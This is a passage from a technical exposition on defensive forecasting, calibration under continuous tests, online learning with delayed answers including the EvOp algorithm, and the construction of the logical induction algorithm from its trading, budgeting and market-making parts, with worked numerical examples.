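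If the forecaster kept posting exactly 50 cents, the error would be −0.5 each time, and the bets against the sentence would grow until they pushed the price slightly lower, which would make the sentence true. Vovk and colleagues conclude that defensive forecasts for Dawid's sequence approach 0.5 if the features include arbitrarily narrow ones around every point. Both outcomes occur after almost equal forecasts, so anyone who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimals sees 0.5 for an event that happens about half the time.

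Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors. They consider a sequence of sentences in which the nth sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, and they show that this price approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the price were below 49 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and be right every time. If it were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell on those days and also be right every time. For any other threshold between zero and a dollar, the price likewise approaches the threshold.

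Requiring tests to be continuous excludes sharp decision rules, which some people use. In Dawid's example, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so a traveller who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 50% carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) argues that such sharp rules are seldom necessary. The traveller is indifferent at the threshold, so he loses little if, near it, he randomises and lets the probability of taking the umbrella rise gradually with the forecast. For people who decide this way, calibration under continuous tests is good enough.

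### Randomising the forecast

The other way to get around Dawid's example is to draw the forecast at random. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who does this can be calibrated in the strict sense, with separate records for forecasts of 69.9% and 70%. The result holds even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the forecast drawn.

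Foster and Hart give a particularly simple procedure. The forecaster uses only a grid of values, such as 0, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value x, let G(x) be the number of rainy days that followed a forecast of x, minus the number there should have been:

G(x) = (rainy days after forecast x) − x × (all days with forecast x).

If G(x) is zero for some x, the forecaster announces that x. Otherwise, G(0) must be positive, because there can't be fewer than zero rainy days, and G(1) must be negative. So G changes from positive to negative between two neighbouring values on the grid. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the average of G zero.

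Suppose it has rained three more times than expected after forecasts of 40% and six fewer times than expected after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, which makes the expected past error 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 6 = 0. The quantity to control is again the product of the past error G and the new error. The expected product is 2/3 × 3 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it rains, and also 0.2 if it stays dry. If the forecaster simply announced 40% and it rained, the product would be 1.8.

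The remaining 0.2 comes from the gap between the two forecasts, so a finer grid makes it smaller. Foster and Hart prove that a variant of the procedure that uses average errors instead of the totals G has a long-run calibration error of at most half the grid spacing. That is 5 percentage points for a grid in steps of 10%, and no method that forecasts only grid values can guarantee a smaller error.

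Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that the method using random forecasts follows from the one using continuous tests if the gambler's stakes are smoothed to make them continuous. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster never needs to randomise between more than two values. Perdomo and Recht compute a deterministic forecast and round it at random to a neighbouring grid point, with probabilities that leave the average unchanged. On a grid of tenths, for example, 0.43 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3. If the number of grid points is about the cube root of T, the total error at each point is at most of order T^(2/3) with high probability, the same rate as most calibration methods.

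But randomising doesn't help with the sentence about its own price. The sentence refers to the price the market posts, so any draw below 50 cents makes it true and any other draw makes it false. Foster and Hart call a forecast leaky if the outcome may depend on it. Their deterministic method remains calibrated under continuous tests when forecasts leak, because its guarantee holds for every outcome, even one chosen after the forecast is known. A random forecast's guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so an opponent who sees the draw can break it. A market whose sentences can mention its prices therefore needs continuous traders.

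### Regret from the same argument

Perdomo and Recht derive several standard results of online learning from defensive forecasting. They start with an identity. Let f(p, y) be any score that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Then

f(p, y) − [p f(p, 1) + (1 − p) f(p, 0)] = (y − p) × [f(p, 1) − f(p, 0)].

The expression in brackets on the left is the expected score if the outcome were random and equal to 1 with probability p. The right-hand side is a weighted forecast error. If the weight f(p, 1) − f(p, 0) is one of the features, these errors sum to at most M√T over T rounds. For such scores, the forecaster can treat the outcomes as if they had been drawn from the forecasts, up to an error of that size, even if an opponent chose them.

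To get low regret, the forecaster computes a defensive forecast p in each round and takes the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the outcome were a coin toss with bias p. If the outcomes were such coin tosses, no fixed action would have a lower expected loss. Over T rounds, the actual total losses differ from the expected ones by at most a constant multiple of √T, both for the actions taken and for any fixed action. Perdomo and Recht obtain a regret of at most 2B√(2T) relative to the best fixed action, where B is the most that the outcome can change an action's loss. For squared loss, B is 1, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 283.

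The loss function need not be convex here, but the weight for the chosen action must change continuously with p. It does for squared loss, because the best action is to announce p itself. It doesn't if the action is a guess of 0 or 1, because the best guess switches abruptly at p = 0.5. The result can't cover this case, because an opponent can always pick the outcome that wasn't guessed.

A single forecaster can meet several of these goals at once by combining their lists of features. Perdomo and Recht give a method whose forecasts are calibrated under continuous tests and have a squared loss close to that of the best linear formula in the available data. Each added goal makes M larger.

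For comparison with N experts, they use products instead of squares, which gives better bounds. Imagine an account for each expert with a balance of

exp(λ × (forecaster's loss so far − expert's loss so far)),

where λ is a positive number. Each account starts at $1. If the forecaster can keep the total from growing, no account ever exceeds $N, and the regret is at most (ln N)/λ.

For log loss, λ = 1 works, and an expert's balance then changes as a Kelly bettor's share of the wealth does. The mean of the experts' forecasts, weighted by their balances, is the only forecast that keeps the total from growing under either outcome, so defensive forecasting gives the same forecast as the Kelly market's price. For squared loss, λ can be as large as 2. The regret is then at most (ln N)/2, or about 3.5 with 1,000 experts, which is a quarter of the earlier bound of 2 ln N.

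These bounds also cover experts who revise their advice after seeing the forecast. The forecaster must know in advance how the experts would respond to each possible forecast, and the search for a zero requires their responses to be continuous. In logical induction, traders' orders are also continuous functions of the prices.

All of this depends on the choice of tests. Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster who must name upper limits that the outcomes stay below 90% of the time. The forecaster can do this without looking at any data, by naming an absurdly high limit in nine rounds out of ten and an absurdly low one in the tenth. Regret bounds have the same weakness when the benchmark is poor.

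The method can still do well in practice. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) applies it to boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a stronger one. In one experiment, the defensive method had a loss of 0.012, compared with 0.089 for an unrestricted least-squares fit. It also has no parameters to tune. A competing method, AdaBoost.OL, had slightly lower error on one measure at the smallest learning rate tested.

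### Many events at once

With a single event, the forecaster only has to search an interval of prices for a zero of the gambler's stake. With several events, the stake in each one may depend on all the prices. Suppose a gambler's stake is q − 0.5 in the first event and 0.5 − p in the second, where p is the price of the first event and q is the price of the second. If the forecaster sets one price at a time, starting from q = 1, the stake in the first event is positive, so p must be 1. The stake in the second event is then negative, so q must be 0. Then p must be 0, q must be 1 again, and the cycle repeats. Setting both prices to 0.5 makes both stakes zero, but the forecaster has to find the two prices together.

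Such prices always exist if the stakes are continuous. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extend the one-event theorem to a general class of forecasting games, including forecasts of events with more than two outcomes. Foster and Hart derive the existence of suitable forecasts from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves some point unchanged. Their map raises the prices of events the gambler would buy, lowers the prices of those the gambler would sell, and moves the result to the nearest permitted list of prices. At prices that the map leaves unchanged, the gambler cannot gain. Foster and Hart also show that the existence of such forecasts implies Brouwer's theorem, so no simpler argument could replace the theorem in general.

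Brouwer's theorem does not provide a fast way to find the point. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) shows that a fast deterministic algorithm for weak calibration could be used to solve a problem that most computer scientists believe is intractable. The paper defines weak calibration for an event with d possible outcomes. The definition divides each forecast among nearby grid points, in proportions that change continuously with the forecast, and adds up the errors at all the grid points.

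Computing an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game reduces to calibration. In such an equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a little by switching strategies alone. To find one, the calibration algorithm is run on an imaginary sequence of plays, forecasting in each round what both players will do. Each player then picks a best response to the forecast for the other player, smoothed so that it varies continuously with the forecast, and the algorithm receives these responses as the next outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, then in rounds with a forecast near p, the players' average behaviour is close to p. Their behaviour in those rounds is also nearly a best response to p. So a typical forecast p is nearly a best response to itself, which makes it an approximate equilibrium.

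In matching pennies, for instance, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the algorithm keeps forecasting that each player will show heads 70% of the time. The first player responds with heads and the second with tails, so the forecast is wrong about both. Only forecasts close to 50% for each player can last.

Computing Nash equilibria is complete for PPAD, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Hazan and Kakade conclude that unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD in polynomial time, no weak calibration algorithm can reach every precision ε with an error of ε^c, for some fixed c > 0, in total time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. This result concerns how the running time grows with d. For a single yes-or-no event, the method of halving the interval is still fast.

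Randomised forecasts remove the need for a fixed point. Foster and Hart compute theirs with a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But the program runs over every point of the grid, and ten outcomes with probabilities in steps of 10% already give 92,378 points. *Defensive Generation* (2026) reduces the computation for tests that are less demanding than full calibration. Its algorithm uses regret minimisation to find a probability distribution over forecasts under which the gambler's expected gain is at most a small tolerance ε for every outcome. The running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions and 1/ε.

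This shortcut again protects the forecaster only on average over the random draw. A logical inductor must post definite prices for many sentences at once, and some of those sentences may refer to the prices, so its algorithm has to search for a fixed point.

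## Predicting long computations when the answers come late

Forecasters who set prices against a gambler or reweight experts need to know how their past forecasts turned out. With mathematical claims, this information can come very late. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, written shortly before the work on logical induction at the same institute, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) treated logical uncertainty as an online learning problem with late answers. They found that when answers come late, average regret can stay high even for a forecaster who makes the best possible predictions. They also designed an algorithm that meets a different standard.

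Suppose someone has a physics simulator and wants to know where a ball will end up in an environment too large to simulate. They can run many small environments, train a learner to predict medium-sized ones from them, and check its predictions by running the medium-sized ones. Then they can use the learner to predict the result in the large environment. As the learner moves on to bigger computations, it is always predicting results well beyond those it has seen, so the wait for each answer keeps growing.

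### The cost of a limited delay

If every answer arrives a fixed number of rounds late, a simple remedy is to split the rounds among several copies of an ordinary algorithm, as Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) do in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*. With a delay of two rounds, the first copy predicts in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 5, 8, and the third in rounds 3, 6, 9. Each copy receives the answer to its previous prediction before it predicts again, so its usual regret bound applies.

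With a delay of d rounds there are d + 1 copies, and each plays T/(d + 1) rounds. Adding up their bounds for N experts gives a total regret of at most

√((d + 1)(T/2) ln N).

With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 99, this bound is about 1,860, ten times the bound without delay. Over a million rounds it is about 18,600, or 0.019 a round, so the average still goes to zero. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, give this order of growth as the best possible. An opponent can force it by keeping the outcome fixed within each block of d + 1 rounds. The forecaster sees no answer from a block until the block is over, so each block amounts to a single prediction whose loss is counted d + 1 times.

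*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends the method to delays that vary. The forecaster assigns each round to a copy that isn't waiting for an answer, and starts a new copy if all of them are waiting. The number of copies is therefore one more than the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. If the delays are independent random draws with a finite mean, this number grows slowly, even though a single delay can be arbitrarily long. For delays that average 10 rounds, the expected maximum over 10,000 rounds is at most 49.

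Delay does less harm if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. A late answer is as informative as a prompt one, so the forecaster loses only by making some poor choices while waiting. Joulani and colleagues prove that delay adds a term to the regret in this case, whereas it multiplies their bound for arbitrary outcomes.

Later bounds use the total delay D, the sum of the delays over all rounds, in place of the longest delay. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) credits Quanrud and Khashabi with a bound of order √((D + T) ln N) for forecasters who eventually see every expert's loss. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) obtains the corresponding bound for a general class of convex problems, with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the delays in advance.

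A learner can limit the effect of a few extremely late answers by skipping those rounds. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) uses this approach under bandit feedback, and Ryabchenko and colleagues build skipping into their 2026 method. A skipped round adds at most a constant to the regret, and its delay no longer counts toward D. If ten early answers out of 10,000 never arrive, they add nearly 100,000 to D and so about 316 to √D, while skipping them adds only about 10 to the regret.

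Average regret therefore vanishes even when delays have no upper limit, provided they grow slowly enough. If the answer to round t arrives √t rounds late, the total delay D is of order T^1.5 and the regret is of order T^0.75, which is small compared with T. But if the delay is proportional to t, D is of order T² and the bound is of order T, so it no longer guarantees that average regret vanishes. The same happens if a fixed fraction of the answers never arrives, because skipping those rounds adds an amount proportional to T to the bound. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) extends the total-delay bound to every interval of rounds, but it also assumes that all answers arrive before the game ends.

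### A model with random outcomes

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor place no limit on the delays. Their model has an infinite sequence of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … In each round, the forecaster receives an observation, a finite and possibly empty list of earlier or later outcomes with their positions in the sequence. Some outcomes may never appear.

As a simplification, the environment is a joint probability distribution over outcomes and observations. The correct probability of an outcome is then its chance given everything observed so far. If the outcomes were instead outputs of fixed programs, it would be unclear which probability a forecaster with limited computing time should assign to them.

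A forecaster turns the observations into a prediction, or abstains. Abstention matters because some sequences are only partly predictable. Suppose the odd positions record which programs eventually halt, and the even positions record whether the 10th, 100th, 1,000th, etc. digits of π are 7s. No computable method can predict all the halting results, but a good learner should still give each of these π digits about a 10% chance of being a 7 until it can compute the digit. A forecaster that predicts only the π digits can abstain on everything else, and the learner can follow its predictions for those digits.

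Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor call a forecaster Bayes-optimal if it predicts only outcomes that the environment will, with probability 1, eventually reveal, and if each prediction has the lowest possible expected loss given the observations. Under squared loss, each prediction is then the correct probability. They call a forecaster consistent if its expected regret per round goes to zero, which is the no-regret property in expectation.

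### Why good forecasts can have high regret

The counterexample is a random version of the opening section's sequence, with blocks of length 1, 10, 100 and so on. One fair coin toss per block determines the outcome of every round in that block. The forecaster learns the result only after the block ends, so 50% is the correct forecast in every round.

The table compares this forecaster with two gamblers, one who always says heads and one who always says tails. It shows their total squared losses if the first four coins land tails, heads, tails, heads.

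| Rounds so far | Latest coin | Always 50% | Always heads | Always tails | Average regret of "always 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 | heads | 2.75 | 1 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 111 | tails | 27.75 | 101 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 1,111 | heads | 277.75 | 101 | 1,010 | 0.16 |

The average regret doesn't go to zero, however the coins land. As in the earlier example, each block makes up at least nine tenths of all rounds when it ends. The gambler who was right about that block then has an average loss of at most 0.1, while the correct forecasts have an average loss of 0.25.

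No other method can do better in expectation. A forecast p for an unseen fair coin has an expected squared loss of (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, which is at least 0.25. After n rounds that end with a complete block, any forecaster therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.25n, while the better gambler has a loss of at most 0.1n. The expected regret is at least 0.15n, so no forecaster is consistent in this environment.

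An experts algorithm can do much worse here than always forecasting 50%. Suppose it uses exponential weights on these three experts with a learning rate of about 0.028, the rate for a game of 11,111 rounds. After the four coins in the table, "always heads" leads "always 50%" by 177 points and has more than 99% of the total weight. The algorithm then gives heads a probability of 99.7% for each of the next 10,000 rounds. The next coin is fair, so the algorithm's expected loss is about 0.5 a round, twice that of the correct forecast, 50%.

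Giving later rounds less weight could fix this, but Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor reject the idea because one would have to choose the weights separately for each environment. If the loss in round n counts in proportion to 1/n, every block has roughly the same total weight, and one long block can't restore a gambler's record. But if the blocks instead have lengths 10^10, 10^100, 10^1,000 and so on, the latest block again accounts for about nine tenths of the total weight, because the sum of 1/n over the first M rounds is about ln M.

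Choosing weights to suit the delays can be reasonable for other purposes. Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study players who learn a game by repeated play in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays*. They note that when the delay in round t grows like t log t, every algorithm has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. But with suitable weights on the rounds, the average weighted regret of two standard algorithms still goes to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the weighted average of play then converges to the set of Nash equilibria. The players here want to find an equilibrium, so they can accept heavy losses along the way.

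### Scoring forecasters one answer at a time

The gamblers do well because they can make thousands of bets on one coin before anyone learns how it landed. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor remove this advantage by counting a prediction only if the forecaster made it after the answer to the previous counted prediction had arrived. They call such a list of predictions independent. For the coins, an independent list contains at most one prediction per toss.

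The algorithm is called EvOp, short for "eventually optimal". It takes a numbered, possibly infinite list of forecasters, at least one of which must always make a prediction. In each round, EvOp compares every forecaster i with every rival j at precision levels m = 1, 2, 3, and so on. For squared loss, the steps are as follows.

1. Go through the past rounds in order and find the first in which i and j both made predictions that differ by more than 1/m. This round is a test.
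2. Ignore all further disagreements until the answer to the test arrives. Then look for the next test in the same way.
3. For each test with a known answer, take the loss of i, minus the loss of j, minus a small allowance ε/m², where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Add these up to get S(i, j, m).
4. Give forecaster i a score equal to the largest value of i − j − m + S(i, j, m) over all rivals and precisions. Include the case m = 0, in which there are no tests and S is zero.
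5. Among the forecasters that make a prediction in the current round, copy the one with the lowest score.

A forecaster's score thus reflects its worst comparison with any rival. Because of the terms −j and −m, a rival far down the list, or one that differs only slightly, needs a bigger lead to affect the score. These terms also keep the search finite, because a rival's lead can't exceed the number of answers so far. The term i favours forecasters near the start of the list.

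Suppose the list for the coin environment is "always heads", "always 50%" and "always tails", and ε is 1/2. Before any answers arrive, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, so EvOp copies "always heads". This gambler's predictions differ from the 50% forecaster's by 0.5, so their tests begin at precision m = 3, with one test per coin. Each tails raises the gambler's total S by 0.75 − 0.06 and each heads lowers it by 0.25 + 0.06, so S rises by 0.19 per coin on average. The gambler's score passes 1 once S passes 5. In this comparison alone, that takes about 26 coins on average, or roughly 10^25 rounds.

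### What EvOp guarantees

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster on the list is Bayes-optimal and makes infinitely many predictions, EvOp's loss converges to that forecaster's loss in the rounds where the forecaster predicts. EvOp does not require advance information about which forecaster this is or in which rounds it will predict.

For squared loss, the main step is a short calculation. If the correct probability is q, a forecast p has an expected loss of

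q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

In each test against the optimal forecaster, a rival's expected loss is therefore higher by more than 1/m², which exceeds the allowance ε/m². If the rival keeps failing such tests, its score goes to infinity. The optimal forecaster can do worse than a rival by chance, but each test begins only after the previous answer is known, so its expected loss in every new test is lower than the rival's. The probability that its total S against a given rival ever exceeds a level Λ falls exponentially with Λ. Adding up these probabilities over all rivals and precisions shows that, with probability 1, the optimal forecaster's score stays bounded.

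Forecaster i always scores at least i − 1, so only finitely many forecasters can ever score below the bound. Any of them that keeps disagreeing with the optimal forecaster by more than a fixed amount eventually has a higher score. The remaining candidates all make nearly the same predictions as the optimal forecaster, so EvOp does too.

The guarantee on speed is extremely weak. It assumes a finite list of forecasters who always make predictions and never stop disagreeing. Let g(n) be a round by which the nth answer has arrived, and let h(n) be a round by which the next disagreement after round n has occurred. To keep the chance of failure below p, EvOp needs a number of tests proportional to log(1/p), and the waits compound:

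h(g(h(g(… h(g(1)) …)))).

Suppose the forecasters disagree in every round, so that only g matters. If g(n) is 10n, then 20 tests may take 10^20 rounds. If g(n) is 2ⁿ, the first four tests may take until rounds 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth may take until a round whose number has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling these bounds weak "is an understatement". If the outcomes are the outputs of all possible programs, g is infinite, because some programs never produce an output.

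The theorem is also limited to lists that include an optimal forecaster. Suppose the correct probability is always 70% and the two forecasters on the list say 60% and 20%. If answers came promptly, a standard experts algorithm would have a loss close to the first forecaster's, or lower. The theorem about EvOp gives no guarantee in this case, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor leave open how to match the best available forecaster when none is optimal.

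### Separating delay from logic

Average regret is high in the coin example because the delay grows in proportion to the time elapsed and the outcomes are correlated while the forecaster waits. The problem is not specific to logic, since the outcomes are random. Delay alone would not cause it either. If the environment tossed a new coin in every round and the answers came just as late, each gambler would be wrong about half the time, with an average loss of about 0.5, and the 50% forecaster would soon be far ahead.

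Both conditions can hold for deterministic computations. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor imagine a physics simulation with a chaotic component that appears many times in large environments. All copies behave alike, but no forecaster can tell how they will behave until the simulation has run. An expert who makes the same extreme guess about every copy can then gain or lose a great deal at once, as the gamblers do. The remedy of judging forecasters only where answers arrive in time also appears in logical induction, in a theorem about the average accuracy of prices.

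Logical facts are not random, so it is hard to say what makes a probability for one correct. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor turn to algorithmic randomness, which counts a fixed sequence as random if it passes every computable test that a truly random sequence passes with probability 1. Their proofs use only properties of that kind, so they expect EvOp to work on such sequences. But no computable forecaster can find a pattern in these sequences, so the outputs of long computations are not random in this sense, because a slow enough program can compute them. They need a sequence that looks random to every efficient forecaster, and they had no satisfactory definition of one in their paper. The assumption behind a logical inductor's 10-cent price for remote digits of π is of this type, since it concerns only efficient rules.

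A good reasoner should also respect logical relations between claims. Even before running a program, it should give "this program will halt and output 1" and its denial probabilities that add up to about 1. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor see no reason to expect this of EvOp, which compares forecasters only on individual outcomes after the answers arrive. In a betting market, a trader can profit when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, without waiting for the program to finish. The same is true when a sentence and its double negation have different prices.

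## The logical induction algorithm, part by part

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one. Their algorithm, LIA, combines all efficient traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader gains almost nothing. LIA has three subroutines. TradingFirm adds up the traders' orders, Budgeter limits what each trader can lose, and MarketMaker finds the prices.

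Each of the three components has a counterpart in online learning. MarketMaker is a form of defensive forecasting applied to many sentences at once. Budgeter serves the same purpose as the Kelly market's rule that nobody's wealth can fall below zero. TradingFirm uses unequal starting weights, the same method that lets a forecaster handle an infinite list of experts.

### Pricing against one combined trader

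A trader's order for the day is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The formula may add and multiply prices and fractions, take the larger of two values, and divide by anything that is at least 1, so it is always continuous. The trader's program runs once to produce the formula, and MarketMaker can then evaluate the formula at any number of candidate prices.

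Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's theorem, as in defensive forecasting for several events. Garrabrant and colleagues apply it to a map that changes the price of every sentence φ in the order:

new price of φ = old price of φ + shares of φ the trader would buy at the old prices.

Sales count as negative purchases, and the map limits the result to between 0 and 1. Only the prices that the map leaves unchanged matter, so adding shares to a price doesn't need to make economic sense. At those prices, any sentence the trader buys must cost $1 and any sentence it sells must cost nothing, so the trader can't profit from any trade.

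The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker uses an approximation. On day n, it tries finite lists of rational prices in a fixed order and stops at the first one where the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The search always ends, because rational prices close enough to the exact solution pass the test. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

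"Every world" here includes inconsistent ones, such as a world where φ and "not φ" are both true. MarketMaker can therefore test a list of prices by checking only the case where every sentence the trader buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. It uses no logic and never reads the database of proved sentences. Logical knowledge affects the prices only through the traders and their budgets.

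Suppose the combined trader consists of two traders with weights 1/2 and 1/4. At price p, the first wants to buy 0.7 − p shares of φ and the second wants to buy 0.4 − p. The combined order is

1/2 × (0.7 − p) + 1/4 × (0.4 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.2, and after weighting, both amounts are 0.05. As in the Kelly market, the price is an average of the two opinions, with the first counting twice as much.

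The search does not find this price immediately. Suppose the same order arrives every day, and MarketMaker tries fractions with small denominators first: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on.

| Day | Largest gain allowed | Price posted | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.25 to 0.0625 | 1/2 | 0.0375 | −0.0375 |
| 5 onwards | 0.03125 or less | 3/5 | 0 | 0 |

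On the first day, even a price of zero passes the test. On the fifth day, a price of 2/3 narrowly fails, because the trader would gain 0.033 if φ were false.

Applying the map repeatedly is a faster way to find the solution in this example, where a starting price of 0 leads to 0.45, 0.56, 0.59 and so on toward 0.6. It fails for the earlier gambler whose stakes in two events were q − 0.5 and 0.5 − p. Unless both prices start at exactly 0.5, each step moves them further from the solution until they reach the edge of the permitted range. The exhaustive search works for every order, and the hardness of calibration suggests that probably no fast method does.

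When the market has several sentences, a trader can affect the prices of sentences it doesn't trade. In the example, neither trader trades "not φ", so MarketMaker leaves its price at zero, as it does for all but finitely many sentences on any day. Now add a third trader with weight 1/8, which trades only on the rule that the prices of φ and "not φ" should sum to 1. If the prices are p and q, this trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each. The combined order for "not φ" is zero only if q = 1 − p. The third trader then buys no φ either, so p is still 0.6 and q is 0.4. Garrabrant and colleagues see such traders, which correct the combined prices without predicting anything, as one of the main differences from ordinary experts algorithms.

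### Keeping losses within a budget

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's orders so that its total losses never exceed b in any plausible world. Without this limit, one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains, and the combined trader might gain nothing even though the market remained exploitable.

On each day, Budgeter considers every world that is still plausible. The money left in a world is b plus the value there of all the trader's past trades. If today's order could lose more than that, Budgeter shrinks the whole order by the factor

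1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left),

using the smallest factor that any plausible world requires. This factor varies continuously with today's prices, so MarketMaker can handle the result like any other order.

Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 once bought a share of ψ for 60 cents and now orders two shares of φ at 50 cents each. If the database contains no information about either sentence, both may be false. In that case the trader would have 40 cents left and lose $1 on the new order, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 0.4 and the trader buys 0.8 shares. If the database already contains ψ, the trader has at least $1.40 and gets the full order.

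The trader also gets the full order if the database contains only "φ or ψ". In a world where φ is false, ψ must be true, and the trader has $1.40 to cover a $1 loss. In a world where ψ is false, φ must be true, and the new order makes money.

Budgeter uses the trader's original orders to calculate how much the trader could have lost in total. In the first of these three cases, that amount is $1.60, which is more than the budget, so Budgeter blocks all the trader's later orders, even if the database soon proves both sentences. The same trader can continue with a budget of $2, which is why TradingFirm includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget.

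Unlike a trader in the Kelly market, who has a single level of wealth, a trader here has a separate level of wealth in each plausible world. Budgeter limits how far the lowest level can fall, and the profit bound for LIA depends on this limit.

### Combining all efficient traders

No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial. On day n, it runs the program in a pair for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order in that time, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

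The combined order is

sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b),

where k and b are whole numbers starting from 1. Trader k stays out of the market until day k, so at most n traders are active on day n. Each of them still appears with infinitely many budgets, but on any given day there is a computable amount that no active trader can have lost so far. Larger budgets make no difference, and TradingFirm can replace all of them with a single term.

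The first trader's weights over all budgets add up to 1/2 and the second's to 1/4, as in the pricing example. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their approach to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which considers all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight.

TradingFirm never changes its weights, whereas an experts algorithm reduces the weight of experts who do badly. A trader loses influence when Budgeter cuts it off, while a trader whose gains are secure in every plausible world can place larger orders within its budget. Success does not increase such a trader's influence on the price if it keeps placing orders of the same size.

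This way of handling wealth can move prices without any new information. Suppose the two traders from the pricing example start trading φ at 60 cents, and φ stays unsettled. If φ is true, the second trader loses 8 cents a day. After 12 days, its version with a $1 budget has only 4 cents left in the worlds where φ is true, and after the next day Budgeter cuts it off. This removes half of the second trader's total weight and raises the price to (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.4)/0.625 = 0.64. About a week later, the first trader's $1 version runs out of money in the worlds where φ is false, and the price returns to 0.60.

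Open bets caused a similar drift in the Kelly market. In a logical inductor, such swings cannot continue forever, because a trader could repeatedly buy φ at 60 cents and sell it at 64, risking only a fixed amount by limiting its holdings. Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader to prove that the price of every sentence converges.

These parts together prove that LIA is a logical inductor. If an efficient trader exploited the market, it would do so within some finite budget, and the combined trader would then exploit the market too. This is impossible because MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's total gain below $1. The combined trader is not itself efficient, since it runs programs with polynomial time bounds of every degree, but MarketMaker's guarantee also covers inefficient traders.

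### A profit bound that holds every day

Garrabrant and colleagues state their main theorem only for the long run, but their lemmas also imply a bound for every day. Let G(k, b) be the total gain of trader k with budget b up to some day, in some world that is plausible on that day. MarketMaker ensures that

sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × G(k, b) < 1.

Budgeter ensures that every G(k, b) is at least −b. The weighted losses of all the traders together are therefore at most the sum of 2^(−k−b) × b. The sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k is 1, and the sum of b × 2⁻ᵇ over all b is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2, so these losses are at most 2. For any single trader, the weighted gain is less than 1 plus what the others can lose, which gives

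G(k, b) < 3 × 2^(k+b).

Garrabrant and colleagues use the same inequality to show that the combined trader exploits the market whenever a single trader does. They do not state this bound as a theorem, but rearranging their lemmas gives it.

If a trader's own losses never reach b, Budgeter never changes its orders, and the bound applies to the trader's actual profit from day k on. The bound holds in every plausible world, whether or not the sentences are ever settled, and it does not grow with time. A trader in LIA with weight w can gain at most 3/w dollars, much as a trader in the Kelly market who starts with a share w of the wealth can multiply it by at most 1/w. Such a bound limits forecasting errors if some trader has a strategy that profits from them.

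LIA satisfies this bound because MarketMaker limits the combined trader's gain each day. The logical induction criterion alone does not imply such a bound, since it allows any prices on finitely many days.

But the constants can be enormous. The first trader on the list, with a budget of $1, can gain up to $12. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $10, the limit is $3 × 2¹¹⁰, or about $4 × 10³³.

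Other weights give much smaller constants. Suppose TradingFirm gave trader k with budget b the weight

1/(k(k + 1)) × 1/(b(b + 1)(b + 2)).

The others could then lose at most 1/2 in weighted sum, and the same argument would give a bound of 1.5 × k(k + 1) × b(b + 1)(b + 2). For the hundredth trader with $10, this is about $20 million.
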